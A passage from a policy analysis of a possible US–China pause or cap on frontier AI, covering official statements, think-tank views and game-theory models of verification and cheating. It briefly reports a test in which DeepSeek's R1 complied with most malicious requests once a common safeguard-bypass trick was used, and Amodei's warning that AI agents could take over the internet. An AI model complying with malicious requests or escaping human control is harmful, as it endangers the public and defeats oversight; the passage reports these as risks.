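Asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, Guo said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. He criticised the essay's approach to China but gave no view on the slowdown itself. At about the same time, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article urging China to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing the dangers of AI. The Korea Times reported that Chen named Claude and GPT as examples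 of models that make it easier to find and weaponise software flaws. Part of his concern therefore arises because China's rivals have the more capable tools.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations a few days before the September summit. Xinhua described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the summit, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about Washington's use of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The spokesperson said the two leaders had discussed AI in depth, and that China took the American position seriously and respected Washington's choice of words, according to a Chinese news report, 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

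The plans for the next round were also modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release.

When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no limit on development or plan to slow down. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on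 human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither American account describes a Chinese commitment to slow down.

Chips caused more open disagreement that month. etnet's *【ＡＩ】特朗普稱只會向中國賣舊款芯片，中國外交部：中方此前已表明立場* (2026) reports that Guo accused Washington of economic coercion and of unreasonably suppressing China's high-tech industry after it tightened its rules, and said that China would take the necessary measures to defend its interests. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes two scholars, neither of whom discussed a cap. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, wanted the United States to take concrete steps to undo the damage, and Wu Xinbo of Fudan University urged officials to put the leaders' earlier understandings into practice.

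Other scholars have supported cooperation in general. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued in 2025 that work on AI safety should rise above geopolitics. In *人工智能安全合作应超越地缘政治干扰*, she also wrote that China's approach to safety reflects its own circumstances and interests. In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that talk of a race leaves less room for useful policy. The article also describes a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, soon after the Trump administration had declared that the United States was racing for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said the declaration had made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.

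Transformer notes that chief executives at Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. This ambition differs from the one in government plans. The statements Transformer collects are about reaching AGI and don't address slowing down. A freeze at the present frontier would stop the labs short of AGI, though they could still try to match the more advanced American models.

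### What Western analysts infer

American officials and analysts often state Chinese intentions with more certainty than the Chinese statements justify. On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That was his prediction, and it doesn't appear in any of the Chinese statements above. The Center for American Progress infers nearly the opposite. It argues that the Communist Party probably fears an uncontrollable model from a hurried American lab more than one from a Chinese lab, since it believes it has its own labs under control. If so, Beijing has a reason to want the leading American labs to slow down even if Chinese labs gain no ground. The inference is plausible and fits Chen's article, but the think tank presents it as likely, not as something Chinese leaders have said.

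Other analysts doubt that Beijing is trying to reach AGI at all. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main blueprint for using AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that the Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government had also made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead.

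This evidence is better than Bessent's assertion because it includes documents and actions. But it describes the government more than the labs, and both accounts predate Kimi K3 and the July letter on pacing. A chip shortage could also explain some of it. Ng points out that betting everything on scale would make little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less capital, so their priorities might change if they had more of both.

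If these analysts are right, the gains and losses in the payoff example should both be smaller. Beijing might, for example, value a lasting lead at the frontier at only +2 and a lasting deficit at −2. With the original odds, racing would then be worth −0.6, and China should give up at most 0.6 for parity. It might not have to give up much, because a freeze would still let Chinese companies put existing models into factories, hospitals and robots. On this reading, China could give up little by pausing mainly because the frontier matters less to it, and the prospect of parity would be a weak reason to sign.

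## Would the United States accept it, and would the agreement hold?

A mutual halt would preserve America's lead, whereas a cap could let Chinese labs catch up. That makes a cap attractive to China and gives the United States the most reason to refuse. Whether the United States would accept one depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is and how it rates its chances of winning. The agreement would also get harder to keep over time, because growing stocks of chips would leave each country less time to react if the other cheated.

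### What Americans have proposed

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, just after Amodei published his essay. He said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers and that he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that the next day he called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. If he is right that the danger is small and that America is winning, a pause that led to parity would give up a valuable lead for little benefit. The "joint guardrails" he announced in November are too vague to show whether his position has changed.

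Treasury Secretary Bessent objected more narrowly that China would refuse a pause. The Center for American Progress notes that, on an optimistic reading, he could change his answer if China cooperated.

Others want to lengthen the American lead first. In its May paper, Anthropic argued that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments afraid to regulate. It also argued that safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large advantage. It was worried partly about how Chinese labs handle risk. By 2025, only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results. In a CAISI test, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

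IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI compute and a lead of about eight months. It thinks tighter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over 100 times and add several months to the lead. It also cites an industry estimate that stopping unauthorised distillation could add about seven months. IFP says the lead might exceed two years in the best case, but the current lead and the gain from stopping distillation total only 15 months, so the other measures would have to add more than nine. IFP argues that a longer lead would let American companies move chips from automated research into safety work and give American negotiators more leverage.

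The US government has been cautious about using its advantage over China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September that the administration had held back from sanctioning Chinese companies over distillation and from cracking down harder on chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. Beijing can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and many components in American data centres come from China. The November rule on rented chips suggests that Washington is now more willing to risk retaliation.

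The Center for American Progress wanted negotiations to start at once. Before the September talks, it proposed an emergency channel, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. It argued that the two countries don't have to trust each other as long as both see the danger of losing control of AI. The incident channel that Washington announced after the summit resembles the proposed emergency channel.

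*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, mocks opponents who treat every call for a joint pause as a call for America to stop alone. The dialogue's supporter of a pause argues that China has the stronger incentive to pause because it is losing the race. That argument works only for a pause that lets China catch up.

### Did Anthropic change its position?

Anthropic changed its position on the speed of AI development but not on China. The May paper supported talks on safety and didn't ask American companies to slow down. By early September, the company was saying that the world would benefit from a verifiable way to coordinate pacing "as soon as possible". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models.

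The essay's requests to Washington were much like those in the May paper. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay asked the government to restrict chip sales and act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. NDTV reports that Amodei wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

These positions are compatible if the lead is what makes the slowdown possible. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei doesn't want to stop training and accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. Slowing down further would require China's cooperation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai makes a similar point about Anthropic's idea of a pause, which would need verification and the participation of leading labs in both countries.

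### Widening the lead before a pause

A longer lead would give the United States more time to pause alone. In Gan's model, a leader that pauses stays ahead for 12 months, and halving diffusion extends the longest safe pause to about 15 months. In Gan's very high-risk scenario, the probability of catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or loss of control of AI, is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month American pause with continued safety research lowers it to 29%, and the longer pause lowers it to 18%.

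Those reductions assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the model's final milestone, for example because it can then protect everyone. If the second country's AI development stays dangerous until that country also reaches the milestone, a 12-month American pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. A longer lead is therefore a poor substitute for an agreement if China's AI could cause the catastrophe.

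The effect on negotiations is harder to judge. Supporters of controls argue that China will agree to a pause only if it expects to lose the race, so the United States shouldn't give up its main advantage before the talks. Others argue that China would refuse a deal that kept it permanently in second place. alesziegler, a pseudonymous commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that China was behind in almost every technology in 1990 and has since caught up in many, so its leaders have reason to think they can do it again.

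The invented payoffs used earlier for China show how both arguments can be right. There, racing was worth −3 and a freeze at the existing ranking was worth −4. Suppose that tighter controls cut China's chance of a lasting lead to 10%, leave a 20% chance of parity and raise the chance of a lasting deficit to 70%. Racing is then worth

0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.7 × (−10) = −6

If the United States offers a freeze before the controls have widened the gap, the freeze is still worth −4 to China, and China should accept it. If the United States waits until the gap has doubled and the freeze is worth −8, China should refuse. In this example, the threat of a wider lead makes a deal easier, but widening the lead makes a freeze at the existing ranking harder to accept. Offering to relax the controls as part of the agreement would keep their bargaining value without leaving China permanently behind.

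Widening the lead also takes time. Anthropic's May paper describes a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In September, Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months unless researchers slowed down. If he is right, much of the danger could come before the United States has widened its lead.

Public arguments for a longer lead may also make talks harder. In a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger".

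### The agreement as a game

Gan's agreement game concerns a pause in which both countries stop capability research and continue safety research. At each review date, each government chooses whether to keep pausing or secretly advance. Its payoff is

payoff = probability of avoiding catastrophe × what the country then has − costs

Gan gives each country 1 for surviving and 4 for full strategic control, which the two share equally unless only one advances. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each country gets

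0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

A country that advances alone gets all the control:

0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

The four outcomes are:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 for each | leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 for each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so without monitoring both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if neither advanced.

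By the same formula, a pause that ended in parity is worth 2.5 to the United States, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. The United States would refuse the pause if racing were worth more. If racing carries a 40% risk, it is worth less than 2.5 even if the United States is certain to win full control. If racing carries a 10% risk, the same as pausing, the United States should race if it expects more than about 67% of the control. At a 20% risk, that threshold rises to about 78%. Trump's confidence in winning therefore supports racing only if he also thinks that racing adds little danger.

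### How much monitoring would be enough?

Monitoring deters a secret advance only if the other country can respond in time. In the game, a country that discovers a secret advance restarts its own research, and both countries get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the country would get only 0.6 by continuing to pause.

If inspectors would detect an advance at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond, the probability that the cheater escapes is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

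e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. With 12 months to respond, m has to be about 0.032. Inspectors would then have a 32% chance of catching the cheater in time. That is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted real protection would need much more monitoring.

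Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so that is the most it would pay. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27m, which means neither would accept a rate above

1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056

At that rate, cheating is unprofitable only if the other country has at least 6.9 months to respond. If it has less time, the monitoring needed costs more than cooperation is worth.

The cost of verifying the agreement is unknown. IFP says that most of the promising technologies for checking how data centres use their chips don't yet exist as working prototypes. It proposes prizes, a test data centre and mock agreements in which teams try to cheat without being caught. Inspections would cover only known data centres, so intelligence agencies would have to look for undeclared ones.

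### Why the response time shrinks

A mutual halt keeps the capability gap the same, but the longer it lasts, the faster the follower could close that gap. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months even while both countries comply, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to catch up with. The table shows how much time the leader would have to respond. Without an agreement, each side's payoff is 1.0.

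| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | no |

Cooperation is possible until month 18.9 of the planned 36-month pause. If monitoring costs half as much, it is possible until month 31.8, when so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. At the original monitoring cost, if the leader needs two months to restart its research, cooperation is possible only until month 10.9.

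Inspectors would also have to detect violations faster as the pause went on. Ten months would be soon enough at the start, but after a year of pausing, the follower would have overtaken the leader by the time a violation was detected. Growing compute shortens the time inspectors have, so an agreement that also limited new chips would make that time shrink more slowly. But it would also limit how many people could use existing AI, and that use is one of the benefits that make a pause tolerable.

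These dates aren't forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and costs and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. Gan also assumes in the game that being overtaken is decisive, although in Gan's own simulation a leader that waited out the whole pause still reached the final milestone first.

The result changes under the much higher risks in Gan's catastrophe scenario. Restarting is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat, so monitoring doesn't deter cheating. Months of safety research make restarting less dangerous, and cooperation becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, cooperation is worth less and can last only until month 0.1. Even in the more favourable example, the two countries could end up racing, because each does better by racing if it expects the other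 to race.

### Nearly equal rivals

A pause that let China catch up would leave two nearly equal rivals. Each would have less warning of the other's cheating, because a cheater would have a smaller gap to close before taking the lead. Gan tests this by giving the follower more compute while keeping it six months behind, and then by making the countries equal in capability too. If they are equal, a cheater moves ahead immediately. No amount of monitoring would deter cheating if any lead were decisive, so Gan asks how large a lead a cheater would need.

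| Follower compared with the leader | Response time at the start (months) | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| six months behind, research equivalent to 1.7% of the leader's compute | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| six months behind, about 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| six months behind, about 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| six months behind, equal compute | 4.4 | never |
| equal, six-month lead decisive | 6.0 | never |
| equal, nine-month lead decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
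| equal, 12-month lead decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |

With China at a twentieth to a fifth of America's compute, and using it equally well, cooperation would last less than a year at this monitoring cost, even before China caught up. But if monitoring cost half as much, the response time needed would fall to about 3.4 months, so an agreement could start even with a follower that had as much compute as the leader.

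Parity could also make cheating less attractive, since neither country would have a lost lead to recover. Gan's results partly support this. If each country could expect half of the control in a renewed race, cooperation would last until month 18.9. If the leader could expect 60% and the response time stayed the same, cooperation would last only until month 2.9, because the follower would gain less from cooperation and more from successful cheating.

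Real parity would probably equalise those prospects and shorten the response time. Between equal countries, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a cheater needs a 12-month lead, a better result than with a disadvantaged follower. But cooperation can't start if a six-month lead is enough. Parity would therefore help most where small leads have little military or economic value.

Anthropic's warning about close rivals applies to companies that are still racing and cut corners to release models first. They could not do that in a pause that both governments could verify.

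### Terms that could satisfy both sides

A cap reached in stages would let China catch up to parity gradually. The United States could relax chip controls as China opened its data centres to inspectors, while neither country trained anything above the existing frontier. America would learn whether inspections worked before giving up its whole lead, but it would lose response time with each stage. In the six-point example used earlier, the follower needs 12 months to catch up from six points behind and about eight from three. From less than about 2.3 points behind, it needs less than the 6.9 months that Gan's game requires. China would have to open its data centres early and trust Washington to complete the later stages.

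The United States would give up less by sharing safety research. The Center for American Progress argues that better ways to control AI give no country a lasting advantage, because everyone suffers if a rival loses control of its models. It thinks publishing American methods might help even if China didn't reciprocate, since Chinese developers could build them into their open-weight models. In Gan's illustrative example, the risk of a joint pause falls from 10% to 6.8% when the follower matches the leader's safety research, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

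But inspectors would have to check that each country was doing the research. Gan also assumes that this research doesn't speed up capability research, which may be hard to guarantee when the same experiments show how models work. Sharing safety methods wouldn't by itself give China the parity it wants.

A fixed end date would assure China that the ranking wasn't permanent. It would also protect the leader near the end of the pause, when a cheating follower would no longer have time to overtake. In Gan's main example, monitoring is affordable until month 18.9, and the follower then needs 6.9 months to catch up. This implies that a pause of up to

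18.9 + 6.9 ≈ 26 months

would have no period in which the leader was unprotected. The five-year pause in Plan A is much longer. The calculation covers only cheating by the follower, and a country could still begin secretly a few months early to get a head start on the next race. The date might also arrive before researchers had solved the safety problems that justified the pause.

The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* suggests tying a pause to conditions instead of dates. The two countries would agree in advance on "red lines" that start a pause and "green lines", such as adequate methods of control, that end it. Neither would have to slow down until the danger was visible, which might make the agreement easier to sign. But it would be harder to apply than one with fixed dates, because each government would be tempted to interpret the lines in its own favour. If China were close to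 catching up, it could avoid a pause by denying that a red line had been crossed. If the United States were ahead, it could prolong a pause by denying that a green line had been reached. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a narrow definition of a security threat and expanding it later, but acknowledges that either side could always find a reason to reject a definition.
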